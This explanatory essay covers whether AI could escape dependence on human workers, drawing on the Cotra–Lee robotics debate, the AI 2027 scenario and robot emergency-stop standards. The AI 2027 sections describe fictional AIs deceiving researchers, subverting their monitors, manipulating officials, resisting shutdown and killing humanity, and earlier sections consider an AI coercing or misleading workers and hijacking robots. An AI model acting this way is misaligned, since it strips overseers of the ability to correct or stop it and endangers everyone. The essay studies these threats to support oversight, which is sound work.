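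An AI's dependence on human labour protects people better against extinction than against loss of control. Dictators depend on the labour of the people they rule, but this rarely lets those people remove them. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over the world and stay in control while people still did essential physical work. It could pay them, threaten them or mislead them about what the work was for. It would have a reason to keep them alive, but no reason to let them correct it.

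AI's dependence on human workers gives more protection when it needs more of them. Cotra guesses that AI now needs tens of millions of people, and Lee did not disagree, though neither offered a calculation. An AI would need something like a state's apparatus to coerce that many people. If it needed only a few thousand, frightened workers or willing collaborators would be enough. Robots could therefore remove most of this protection long before they could do every human job.

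A few irreplaceable specialists might still halt production by refusing to work, but an AI would also know whom to bribe. Training more people for these jobs, in several countries and under different employers, would make it harder for an AI to gain control of them all.

An AI would also have to control the robots for them to free it from human labour. In an earlier essay on AI takeover for Understanding AI, Lee argued that a rogue AI would start without manpower, infrastructure or natural resources, and that few robots, if any, could repair overhead power lines or replace failing servers. In the comments, he considered an AI that had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers, and wanted to build a robot army. He argued that it would need a factory permit, and that local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Workers would guess what they were making, and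 some would tell the government. To build on a remote island, the AI would first need a port and an airport there. Small secret workshops could make plenty of guns, but not the heavy weapons needed to win a global war.

Commercial robot production undermines this argument. Tesla and the Chinese makers already have factories, staff and an ordinary commercial reason to make robots in large numbers. An AI would not need a secret factory if it could hijack robots that customers had already bought. It would still have to get past any controls their makers and owners had installed, so those controls would matter much more than they do in Lee's example.

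Lee proposes keeping AI away from weapons and key infrastructure, though he admits that people may lack the discipline to do so. One of his readers suggested that repair robots should take orders only from an on-site operator, who could control up to ten of them. Another reader replied that inspectors would struggle to tell whether a robot was secretly connected to the internet, and that a ban on robots with human-level dexterity would be easier to enforce. Such a ban would be far more expensive, however, because it would rule out most of the work that makes humanoids worth buying.

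### Whether people could shut AI down by refusing to work

Cotra stresses that AI's infrastructure needs constant repair, but she does not estimate how long it would last without it. That would depend on which workers left. A coal-fired power station needs regular fuel deliveries and staff to deal with faults, so it might stop within days or weeks. Solar panels can work for years with little attention, and a data centre with its own panels and batteries might keep running until its cooling system broke down. A walkout at chip factories would disrupt AI more slowly still. It would cut off the supply of new chips, but chips already in data centres would keep working for years, and more efficient software could still increase the number of AI copies running on them.

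A strike by human workers would stop an AI fastest at power stations and data centres, where staff can usually switch the machines off. If the AI, or an owner who sided with it, had disabled the switches or locked people out, the strikers would have to wait for something important to break. The AI could meanwhile stockpile spare parts or find other workers.

Workers would also have to agree on when to strike. Tens of millions of people in many countries would not all walk out on the same day over a danger that some of them thought imaginary. Power station workers who walked out would be cutting off their own families' electricity too. If robots could already do most of the work, a strike would give employers another reason to buy them.

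Withdrawing human labour is a poor way to shut down an AI in an emergency. It works better as a long-term threat, because an AI that will need repairs next year has to keep people willing to do them.

### How Cotra and Lee reach such different dates

Lee gave a median estimate of 50 years for self-sufficient AI and a 10 to 20% chance that it never arrives. He relies heavily on the slow spread of robots that already work. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where a company called Starship was delivering lunches with small wheeled robots. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no major technical breakthrough. Lee suspects that the need for repairs and human help, along with thin profit margins, held them back. He also expects it to take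 years before most taxis are driverless, although Waymo's already work.

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype humanoid with all the abilities of a person to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. This estimate is not wildly pessimistic, because even at 10 million humanoids a year, the top of the range that Denain and Rivière find plausible three years after a leap in ability, building 100 million would take ten years.

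Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and software at the same time, while AI becomes much more intelligent in general. In her January post, she said there might be a self-sufficient AI population in as little as five years. She asked Lee whether, if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year, he would extrapolate that trend. He agreed that manufacturing costs fall quite predictably once mass production begins, but said nobody can predict when robots will become reliable enough.

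Cotra and Lee are closer in their views on AI itself. According to Cotra, Lee had written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. They disagree about why today's humanoids are of little use, with Cotra leaning towards their brains as the reason and Lee towards their bodies.

Whether software or hardware limits robots may be the most important question in the debate for control. If Cotra is right, a software update could suddenly make existing robots much more capable, whereas Lee expects robots to become capable as makers replace them with better ones, which takes years and is easy to see.

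### Hands and touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, argues in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that makers of humanoid robots are training them on the wrong data because it leaves out touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

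Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She can still see the matches and feel forces in the rest of her hand, but she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long.

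When Brooks wrote the essay, Tesla and its American rival Figure were planning to train their humanoids largely on video of people doing tasks. They hoped to repeat the success of AI trained on huge amounts of speech, pictures and text. Brooks replies that engineers already knew how to capture those signals. Telephone companies, for example, had spent decades working out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has an equally good way to record, store and play back touch, and a video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press.

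Brooks's readers raised some good objections. One pointed out that large language models mastered language from text alone, although sceptics had said a machine could never do so without experience of the world. The same reader admitted that the internet holds no comparable store of data on dexterity. Another mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks called her independence remarkable but said that factory work and nursing require a very different level of dexterity. When a third reader proposed infrared, ultrasound and other sensors as substitutes for touch, Brooks said he had no argument against them. He claims that ordinary video will not be enough, which leaves open how quickly engineers could add what is missing.

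A group at MIT is already collecting touch data with a robot hand attached to a glove. The wearer moves the robot's fingers and feels some of the force on its joints, while sensors record what the robot touches. Simple hands may also be capable of more than Brooks expects. His essay quotes an estimate that robots trained by demonstration were accurate to within 1 to 3 centimetres, but Physical Intelligence's robots have performed high-precision tasks with plain grippers.

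Brooks thinks the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. If he is right, they would arrive at about the time Cotra expects robots to be able to run the whole AI production stack. Brooks has a commercial interest in this view, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to win over investors who prefer humanoids. But Tesla, which has the opposite interest, says the hands are the hardest part of Optimus to engineer.

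AI might not need human-like hands to run a factory. Lee himself suggested that people could redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs, and that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could then do most jobs. This redesign would be easier in new factories built for robots than in the millions of existing buildings, tunnels and substations that AI also depends on.

### Repair

A human body can work for decades and heals most small injuries by itself. Lee contrasts this with a prototype robot that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use, which is why most factory robots still have two-fingered grippers or suction cups.

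Reliability matters a great deal once robots have to repair one another. If each robot runs for seven days and then needs one day of repair by another robot, then at any time one robot in eight is broken and another one in eight is repairing it, leaving three-quarters free for other work. If each repair takes seven days instead, half the robots are broken and the other half are repairing them, so nothing else gets done. Robots would also have to make the spare parts, which would take up more of their time.

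Lee agrees that AI could tolerate frequent breakdowns if it needed only a thousand robots, since it could keep repairing or replacing them, but thinks such breakdowns would be ruinous at the scale of a whole economy.

Poor reliability gives people some control over robots as well as AI, because a fleet that needs human mechanics every week can't resist people for long. But robot owners would pay well for better reliability, so it would be unwise to rely on breakdowns as a safeguard.

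### The last 1% of the work

Lee expects robots to take over 95 to 99% of the work in many jobs and leave a person to do the rest. A robot bolted to the floor can do most of the work on a production line if someone brings it a box of parts, and it is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid that could fetch the box itself. Companies would then hire people for the remaining tasks and expand the whole system.

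The remaining work would also be spread out. Someone has to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. According to Steel for Fuel's *On linemen, robots, hands, and brains*, building robots that can repair power lines will probably take several more leaps in AI, because the job combines delicate handling with unpredictable surroundings.

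If Cotra's "tens of millions" of workers were 30 million, for example, automating 99% of the work would still leave enough for 300,000 people. Probably more would be needed, because one person can't be in two places at once. To reduce the number to 3,000, robots would have to do 99.99% of the work. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, and that people found it very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. Growth would also slow the decline in the number of workers needed. If AI production expanded a hundredfold while robots took over 99% of the work, it would need as many people as before.

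Cotra thinks AI might one day need only thousands of people alongside millions of robots. She expects general-purpose robots to handle most of the rare tasks, much as language models did with intellectual work. Programmers first automated arithmetic and chess separately, but AI learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time, when developers trained one model on a broad range of text.

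Laboratories illustrate how many rare tasks there are. Companies have automated only a few hundred of the 8,000 to 10,000 kinds of scientific instrument in use, according to Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science*. Few laboratories would buy an automated centrifuge for $80,000 when an ordinary one costs $2,000. The company Medra therefore uses general-purpose robots to operate the cheap instruments. If this works, one kind of robot could do hundreds of tasks that would never justify specialized machines, which would support Cotra's argument. However, laboratory work may be easier for robots than other rare tasks, because the instruments are all indoors and within reach of a robot arm.

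Lee accepts that an AI directing human workers, as in Forethought's first stage, could run a whole society a decade or more before robots could replace those workers. He thinks this would require the willing cooperation of tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would not tolerate it.

### Unwritten knowledge in chip factories

AI might also lack knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishing but leaving behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings keep a particular machine from malfunctioning.

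Cotra replies that chip makers would profit from training AI on this knowledge, so AI would probably have it before the workers left. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could study the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee questions how large the profit would be. He suspects that most routine work in chip factories is already automated and that people mainly step in when something goes wrong. Replacing them would save their wages but might not speed up production. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that the United States has struggled to build its own chip industry partly because it lacks trained workers. Cotra added that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, was not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expected from AI companies. Both points are good reasons to think that chip makers will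 try to automate more of this work. Collier also noted that the incentive to automate may be much weaker for makers of the thousands of obscure products that chip factories buy.

Lee and Cotra are partly discussing different situations. Lee imagines human workers vanishing overnight, whereas Cotra imagines them training their replacements for years. An AI that turned on people before that training was complete would face the problem Lee describes. Chip companies could prolong this protection by keeping some essential skills among their staff, but they would have to pay those staff and accept slower automation. Safety concerns may also slow the training of robots beside technicians. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking humanoid because it could injure them if it fell.

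### Routes that bypass robots

Cotra thinks AI might not need humanoids. A superintelligence in a data centre might direct people and ordinary robots to do laboratory research, then use the results to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. These could provide AI with energy, materials and labour without large numbers of robots. Forethought's nanotechnology stage involves similar machines but comes after mass robot production, whereas Cotra thinks they might come before it.

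Lee finds it plausible that the technology for a machine that heals like a finger would take decades to develop, even with very clever AI. He compares the problem to flight, where aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways but nobody is close to building a machine that can land on a branch and has a bird's energy efficiency. Self-healing machines might likewise need technology that does not exist. Cotra thinks a system far more intelligent than any person might find that technology much sooner. Neither can offer much evidence about what such a system would discover.

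If Cotra is right about this route, limiting robot production would not guarantee that AI continued to need people. Governments would also have to watch laboratories that can make new organisms or molecular machines. But the early work would need human workers or existing laboratory robots, so people would have a chance to notice it and refuse to help.

### What each would take as evidence of error

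Cotra would expect AI to become self-sufficient later if general-purpose robots stopped improving over the next couple of years, or if machines of any kind failed to take over more of AI's production stack. She would also like to know why robots have poor hands. The problem would be more serious if nobody could build an excellent hand at any price than if someone could build one for $100 million, because costs usually fall as production grows.

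Lee would expect AI to be able to survive without human workers sooner if humanoids became cheaper, more reliable and far more numerous, even if they were not especially good. He watches humanoids because specialised robots could improve a lot and still leave the last 1% of the work to people. Cotra would count specialised robots too, since they could reduce the number of people AI needs from millions to thousands without any humanoids.

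Humanoid shipments in the first nine months of 2026 were more than double the total for 2025, which is some evidence for Cotra's side by Lee's own test. But few of those robots do demanding work, so their reliability is still unclear.

A better measure would be the detailed map Cotra asks for, showing which tasks in the AI production stack are done by people and which by machines. She suggests starting with TSMC's factories and power generation, then tracking how many people could disappear without affecting the AI. A government with that number could see the check provided by AI's dependence on human workers weakening while it still had time to respond. It would need chip makers and power companies to disclose exactly which workers they could not do without, which would also help anyone who wanted to coerce those workers.

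## The robot economy in the AI 2027 scenario

Ajeya Cotra thinks AI could take over while people still do the physical work it depends on. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed scenario in which this happens. An American company builds a superintelligence, and within about a year AI-directed factories are making a million robots a month. In one of the scenario's two endings, the AI uses robots to become independent of people and then kills them. In the other, a small group of people keeps control of the AI, although the robots arrive even sooner. Comparing the endings helps separate the effect of robots on human control from the control people have already lost before the robots exist.

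### How the authors wrote it

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, founded the organisation and used to work at OpenAI. He wrote the scenario with the blogger Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. They wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and started again many times. The scenario is a forecast in the form of a story, and its robot figures are informed guesses.

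A scenario as detailed as AI 2027 is unlikely to come true as a whole. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors wanted it to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that a specific hypothesis can be worth working through even if it is improbable. In the scenario's footnotes, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the timeline is close to the group's mode (the single most likely outcome) and that the group's median dates are somewhat later. The group also considers its forecast much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, and the AI-directed robot factories appear only in 2028.

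Both endings begin the same way. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research, with a Chinese rival, DeepCent, close behind. By autumn 2027 OpenBrain relies on Agent-4, a research AI that is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers did not intend. Researchers find signs that it has been deceiving them, and someone leaks their memo to the New York Times. A committee of company leaders and government officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 to carry on in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

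### Who orders the robots

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's vote, October 2027 | Keep using Agent-4 | Slow down and reassess |
| AI-directed robot build-up starts | During 2028 | February 2028 |
| A million robots a month | End of 2028 | Projected for mid-2028 |
| Treaty between the US and China | 2029 | July 2028 |
| Who controls the American robots | A misaligned AI | A committee of 10 to 20 people |
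| Events of 2030 | The AI kills almost everyone | People begin to settle the solar system |

In the race ending, humans order the production of the robots. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it instead of to OpenBrain. Agent-5 convinces American generals that China is developing terrifying new weapons, and China's AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones, where an AI plans production and the usual regulations do not apply. Investors put trillions of dollars into the zones, and people who have lost their jobs move there for high pay. Agent-5 uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to tell them how to build the factories. Some factories make consumer goods or weapons, but most of the new capacity goes into building more factories.

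Timothy Lee objects that a rogue AI would struggle to get a permit for a robot factory. This objection is weak in the AI 2027 scenario because the government wants the factory as much as the AI does.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain starts by buying car plants. American factories make about a million cars a month, so AI 2027 estimates that converting a tenth of those factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. This assumes one robot for every car, which is close to the density Epoch AI assumes for a humanoid plant. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by then and can pay for the plants with a fraction of a percent of its shares. AI 2027 projects that the combined output of humanoids, driverless vehicles and specialised factory equipment will reach a million units a month by the middle of the year.

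It is hard to see how production reaches a million robots a month. That would equal the number of cars the whole American industry makes, and OpenBrain has bought only a tenth of that industry. The other 900,000 would have to come from converting more car factories, building new factories in the special economic zones or making machines much simpler than a car, all within about five months. In the race ending, the increase takes until the end of the year, which is easier to believe.

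### Whether factories could change over in months

Kokotajlo defended this speed in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in September 2025. He expects a superintelligence in a data centre to learn quickly how to steer a robot like Tesla's Optimus prototype, so he sees making enough robots as the harder problem. Cars and robots probably use similar components and materials, so a rich AI company would buy car factories or partner with their owners. Unskilled people directed by the AI would do much of the early work, as in Forethought's first stage, until robots could replace them. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, summed up the outcome as a robot economy "in months".

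She asked him whether regulations would lengthen the process. He replied that wartime factories had faced the same obstacles, so historical conversion times already include those delays. He added that those times should shrink if a superintelligence overcomes obstacles faster than people do. A better objection, he said, would be a specific bottleneck that intelligence couldn't remove, such as a scarce element. He had looked into several minerals that critics suggested and found that none came close to being such a bottleneck.

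Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that conversion is about five times as fast as in the Second World War. They cite a claim by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the normal time, though they take it with "a massive grain of salt". They also estimate that Tesla's Shanghai plant produces more than its own weight in cars each year, and suggest that a fully robotic economy might therefore reproduce itself in less than a year. Weight is a crude measure, because a car plant buys its steel, chips and machine tools from other factories.

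In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, discusses Willow Run, the bomber factory that Ford built for the American government. With almost unlimited money and political support, the plant was producing a bomber every hour three years after the government asked for it. Alexander describes the scenario as assuming that a superintelligence could do in one year what 1940s officials did in three. He is sceptical, but admits that he has only "vague heuristics" to set against his colleagues' research.

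Kokotajlo's argument is strongest for delays caused by slow decisions and poor coordination. A superintelligence could order the right part immediately and track it to the factory. It would still have to run some robot joints for a thousand hours to find out how they wear over that time. But it would need a smaller speedup over recent factory conversions than over Willow Run. According to Epoch AI, American companies have converted car plants in 6 to 10 months. An AI that halved this time would get the first plants running in 3 to 5 months.

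The scenario's production volume is harder to defend. Reducers, the gears in robot joints, are the kind of specific bottleneck Kokotajlo asked for. By Epoch AI's figures, the world makes enough of the scarcest types for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If only a quarter of the million robots a month were humanoids, they would need six times that supply. Even if a superintelligence redesigned the robots to need fewer reducers, suppliers would have to change their production. The first converted plants could plausibly open within months of a superintelligence's arrival, but reaching a million robots a month would probably take years.

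A slower robot build-up would not necessarily save anyone in the race ending. Agent-5 cares more about succeeding than about succeeding soon, and AI 2027 points out that Agent-5 would lose almost nothing from a delay of a few years. People would benefit from the delay only if they used it to discover that the AI was deceiving them.

### When people could still have stopped the AI

AI 2027 places the last plausible chance of human control in December 2027, before the special economic zones exist. Agent-5 could already attempt a coup, but it holds back because people could probably still "pull the plug". Instead it works through politics, giving officials excellent advice, trading favours with members of Congress and making sure the oversight committee never sees evidence that would lead it to stop. The officials who use Agent-5 come to dread losing it. By mid-2028 it has completely subverted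 the system that monitors it, and people approve almost everything it recommends.

The AI Futures Project's short summary of the scenario gives the same order of events. The AI first gains so much influence over the American government that the government is "very unlikely to shut it down". A rapid robot build-up follows, and the AI releases its biological weapon once there are enough robots.

In the scenario, people stop wanting to shut down the AI before they lose the ability to do so. In early 2028 they could still cut the power to its data centres, but nobody with the authority to do so wants to. By late 2029 everyone knows that the AI and its robots would overpower them in a fight. AI 2027 does not give a date when shutting the AI down became impossible, but it was presumably between these two points. The robots make permanent a loss of control that has other causes.

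Robots still affect the earlier stage in two ways. Agent-5 persuades the generals to put aside their discomfort about taking people out of military decisions by promising weapons that can resist the ones it says China is building. The lack of robots also restrains Agent-5, which mostly follows the rules because people still have nuclear weapons and greater physical capabilities and could stop it for good. As Cotra argues, an AI that depends on people has a reason not to attack them. In the race ending, this dependence keeps people alive for another two and a half years but does not let them correct the AI.

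### Robots in the slowdown ending

In this ending, only AI research slows down, and just for a few months. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to communicate. Researchers then isolate several earlier versions of Agent-4 and ask each the same questions about its work. The versions can't agree on a story, so their lies contradict one another. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and restarts an older model. It then trains Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read, and uses it to develop better-aligned successors.

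OpenBrain does all this before it converts any car factories. It can shut Agent-4 down because the model runs in the company's own data centres, much as OpenAI could stop its agents in July 2026.

By May 2028 the new robots match or exceed human dexterity for most kinds of movement. The Pentagon gets the first ones, but most of them work in factories or on construction sites. Large AIs in data centres can control them over the internet. A robot that loses its connection uses a smaller AI in its body, which is good enough for most simple jobs. Closing the data centres would therefore make the robots much less capable but wouldn't stop them.

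The outcome is better than in the race ending because the AI that runs the robots is honest with the committee, but the committee has little ability to check this. By April 2028 human researchers cannot keep up with the superintelligence Safer-4, and AIs have written most of the evidence that it is safe. If the researchers have made a mistake, they will find out too late, and the robots will make it permanent, as in the race ending. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he and his co-authors looked for the smallest change to the story that might lead to an acceptable outcome. He called the result an "incredibly terrifying path" that depends on humanity being quite lucky.

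In the treaty of July 2028, the United States and China also deliberately give up some control over their AIs. They agree to replace them with a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, which must enforce the treaty even if someone later orders it not to or tries to retrain it. They will also replace their chips with new ones that run only AIs that comply with the treaty. Neither government can later stop Consensus-1 from enforcing the treaty, so each can trust it.

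China's leaders lose control anyway, because their AI, DeepCent-2, is misaligned and secretly betrays them in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Around 2030 it sabotages their attempts to suppress protests, and a drone-assisted coup removes them from power.

In the United States, the outcome depends on whether the committee gives up its power. It has five to ten technology executives and a similar number of officials, and its AIs control the robots. Robots loyal to the committee would obey an order to fire on a crowd, which human soldiers can refuse, so AI 2027 considers it possible that the committee ends democracy. The committee would have Musk's "robot army" on a national scale, and good control of the AI would make the danger worse.

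### Would fewer robots have helped?

Limiting the number of robots might achieve little, because a superintelligence could be very dangerous without them. Much of the scenario supports this view. Agent-5 wins over the government by talking to people, and according to AI 2027, the plot would work even if it lobbied no better than a typical corporate lobbyist. A ban on robots would not have prevented this, so it could not have kept the AI under control by itself. Biological weapons kill nearly everyone in 2030, and drones hunt down the few survivors. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain is only starting to convert car plants in February 2028, but Safer-3 can already explain how to make an organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. An AI that could hire people and coach them by phone might find a laboratory willing to make something similar.

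The best argument that robots matter is that they affect whether people can regain control. Alexander writes that an unaligned superintelligence would want its own industrial base so that it could kill everyone "without the lights going out". Until it had one, a government under its influence could still change its mind after an election or a serious accident, and technicians could still cut the power. Once robots ran and guarded the power stations, it would be too late to change course. The disagreement between Cotra and Lee about when AI could do without human workers is therefore also about how long people would have to regain control, which is about two years in the race ending but could be decades if Lee is right.

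More time helps only if something reveals the problem, and nothing does in the race ending. People trust the AI more with each week that passes without treachery, and they mock those who predicted disaster. Limiting robots would therefore help most if combined with ways to catch an AI lying, such as the questioning that exposed Agent-4.

Governments would struggle to accept such a limit while they feared each other's robots. Kokotajlo's team tested parts of the scenario in war games, with players taking roles such as the American president or the Chinese leadership. He said that in probably most of the games there was strong demand for a deal, but the two sides did not trust each other to keep it. The team has since written *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) present as a proposal rather than a prediction. It involves an agreement between the United States and China to slow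 AI development.

### How the scenario has held up

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's first year with actual events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that AI progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Scores on a standard coding test had risen much more slowly than they expected, but OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. A later reply from the graders at Second Thoughts said that revenue had since moved further ahead of the scenario.

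In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the same change would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which shifts the period to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

None of the graded predictions concerns robots, because the grading covers 2025 and the robot build-up starts in 2028. The 65% figure is some evidence about when a superintelligence might arrive, but not about how fast it could convert a car plant. In the race ending, robot production reaches a million a month about a year after superintelligence. If that interval held, the revised dates would put this level of output in about mid-2031.

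AI 2027 assumes that several companies, including Tesla, will have produced large fleets of robots by 2027, giving the AI plenty of data for designing better ones. This assumption will be testable soon. As of the end of 2026, Chinese makers have shipped tens of thousands of humanoids, and Tesla has not disclosed how many it has built.

If AI progress is slower than in AI 2027 but robot production keeps growing, the robots could come before superintelligence instead of after it. A superintelligence that arrived in 2030 would have three more years' worth of robots from Tesla and the Chinese makers already at work, so it would not have to persuade generals to build them. The period in which it depended on people could then shrink from two years to the time it took to hijack or update the existing robots, provided they were numerous and reliable enough to keep the power on. Today's robots do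 not meet that condition. If robots meet it before superintelligence arrives, people's chances of recovery will depend much more than in either of the scenario's endings on whether the robots' owners can stop them.

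## Emergency stops and the law on stopping a robot

Engineers were stopping dangerous machines long before anyone worried about advanced AI, usually with a red button that cuts the power without relying on the machine's software. From 20 January 2027, a new European Union law will govern how most robots sold there must stop, including robots that move around on their own and robots that learn. AI in a data centre has no safeguard as old or as well tested, which is a good reason to think that a robot is easier to stop than a model. This reason is weaker for humanoids, which fall over when they lose power.

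### How an emergency stop works

If a robot arm's control program freezes while the arm is swinging, a stop command on the program's screen is useless, because the frozen program would have to carry it out. An emergency stop therefore has a separate circuit. In the traditional design, current flows through closed contacts in the button to a relay, an electrically operated switch that lets power reach the motors. Pressing the button forces the contacts apart, the relay opens and the motors lose power. A broken wire also cuts the current to the relay, so it stops the machine instead of disabling the button. OpenAI's Control Room similarly fails closed, meaning that a failure blocks actions instead of letting them through.

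Many newer machines use a safety controller, a small computer with duplicated parts that check each other. It can trigger a function called safe torque off, which prevents the motors from producing force. The controller contains software, but engineers keep it short, test it separately and don't let the main program change it.

Nobody can check a model made of billions of numbers for every way it might go wrong. If the emergency stop button has its own circuit, engineers don't have to, because the button should work whatever the model does. The circuit also stays the same when the maker updates the model. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* proposes a shutdown module based on the same reasoning.

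ISO 13850, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, sets the main requirements for emergency stops. A single human action must trigger the stop, which has to be available at all times and override every other function. The button must lock in place until someone releases it by hand. Releasing it must not restart the machine, only make a restart possible. Designers must decide which machines each button stops and make this clear to the people nearby.

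Another standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines and defines three categories of stop.

| Stop category | What happens to the power | Effect on a two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off immediately | The robot falls |
| 1 | It stays on until the machine has come to a controlled halt, then goes off | The robot can crouch or kneel first |
| 2 | It stays on after a controlled halt | The robot stands still but keeps balancing |

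ISO 13850 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. Category 2 is suitable for an ordinary pause, but it leaves the motor powered, so the motor could start moving again if its controller failed.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

A category 0 stop is usually safe for an arm bolted to the floor, because brakes clamp the joints when the power goes off. A walking humanoid can fall. Suppose one that is 1.7 metres tall and weighs 70 kilograms is passing a worker kneeling beside a pallet when its arm starts to swing wildly, and a colleague presses the emergency stop. The robot will collapse if its legs go limp, or topple if brakes lock its joints. A rigid post of that height, starting from a five-degree lean, would hit the floor in about 1.2 seconds, with its top moving at about 25 kilometres an hour. A real robot would probably buckle and land less hard, but it could still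 break the worker's bones.

A category 1 stop would give the robot a second or two of power to plant both feet, lower its load and crouch. A timer would then cut the power whether or not the robot had finished. This is safer only if the balance software and leg motors still work. If one of them caused the emergency, the robot may fall anyway.

The maker can reduce this risk by putting the crouch routine in a small, separate program. Pressing the button would immediately block commands from the larger AI model that plans the robot's actions, so only the crouch routine would control the motors. The delay before the power goes off should also be short, since a robot that kept walking at 1.5 metres a second could cover three metres in two seconds.

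Mechanical solutions depend less on software. A robot with a wide, wheeled base stays upright without power, though it can't climb stairs. Dampers in the knees could let a two-legged robot sink slowly, but they would add weight. An employer could also keep people away from where a robot might fall, which would be practical in a fenced factory but not in a hospital corridor.

### The unfinished standard for balancing robots

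Existing standards don't fully cover robots that balance actively and move around industrial workplaces. According to an ISO proposal for a new standard, the rules for driverless industrial trucks exclude robots that balance actively, the rules for industrial robots don't address the risks of moving around, and the rules for service robots don't cover industrial workplaces.

ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, should fill the gap. It covers two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026, it was a committee draft under consultation. National standards bodies normally vote on a later draft before publication, which takes months, so makers are unlikely to have a finished standard when the EU law starts to apply.

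Even the finished standard will cover only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It excludes robots in homes, as well as military and medical robots. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, which would seem to include the humanoids at China's training centre in Liuzhou while an instructor is steering them remotely. ISO plans a second part on integrating the robots safely into particular workplaces.

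The German standards body DIN lists a parallel European version of the standard as having begun in January 2026. This could make the standard more useful in the EU, because if the EU formally recognises a standard, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements it covers. Until then, makers of humanoids have to show in their own way that their stops are safe.

### What EU law will require

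The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. It applies to machines sold or put into service in the EU wherever they are made, so Tesla and the Chinese makers will have to follow it there. Sellers may keep supplying robots that were already on the EU market under the old directive.

The regulation excludes machines specially designed for military or police use, so it will not cover some of the robots whose failure to stop could be most dangerous. It also excludes many household appliances, and authorities may have to decide whether a humanoid robot that does laundry counts as a household appliance.

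Its emergency-stop rules resemble ISO 13850. The device must stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks" and, where necessary, trigger protective movements. This wording allows a controlled crouch. A maker can omit the emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not make the machine stop any sooner. A maker of humanoid robots might argue that this exception applies because its robot would fall, but the argument would be weak if a crouch were feasible.

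The emergency-stop rules don't apply to a mobile machine's travel. A separate provision requires self-propelled machines to slow down, stop and stay still safely on every surface and slope they are meant for. A humanoid's arm movements and its walking may therefore come under different rules. A standard for balancing robots could usefully combine them.

The regulation also requires that losing power or a network connection not create a hazard, and that no moving part or held object fall. A two-legged robot whose battery fails mid-step can't fully comply. If current technology can't achieve a safety objective, the maker must come as close as possible, so regulators will have to judge how much falling is acceptable.

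### Robots that move around on their own

The European Union defines autonomous mobile machinery as machines that can travel and work without an operator constantly involved, while keeping all their essential safety functions. They must either stay inside a protected area or detect people, animals and obstacles that they could endanger. If the maker's risk assessment shows that one measure is not enough, they must have both.

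Where relevant, such a machine also needs a supervisory function, which lets a person follow it from a distance and receive alerts. The supervisor may only use this function to start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to run when the function is off, so switching off supervision should also stop the robot. The robot must perform its safety functions by itself even when following a supervisor's order, so neither a supervisor nor someone who had hijacked the supervisor's controls should be able to make a compliant robot ignore a person in its path.

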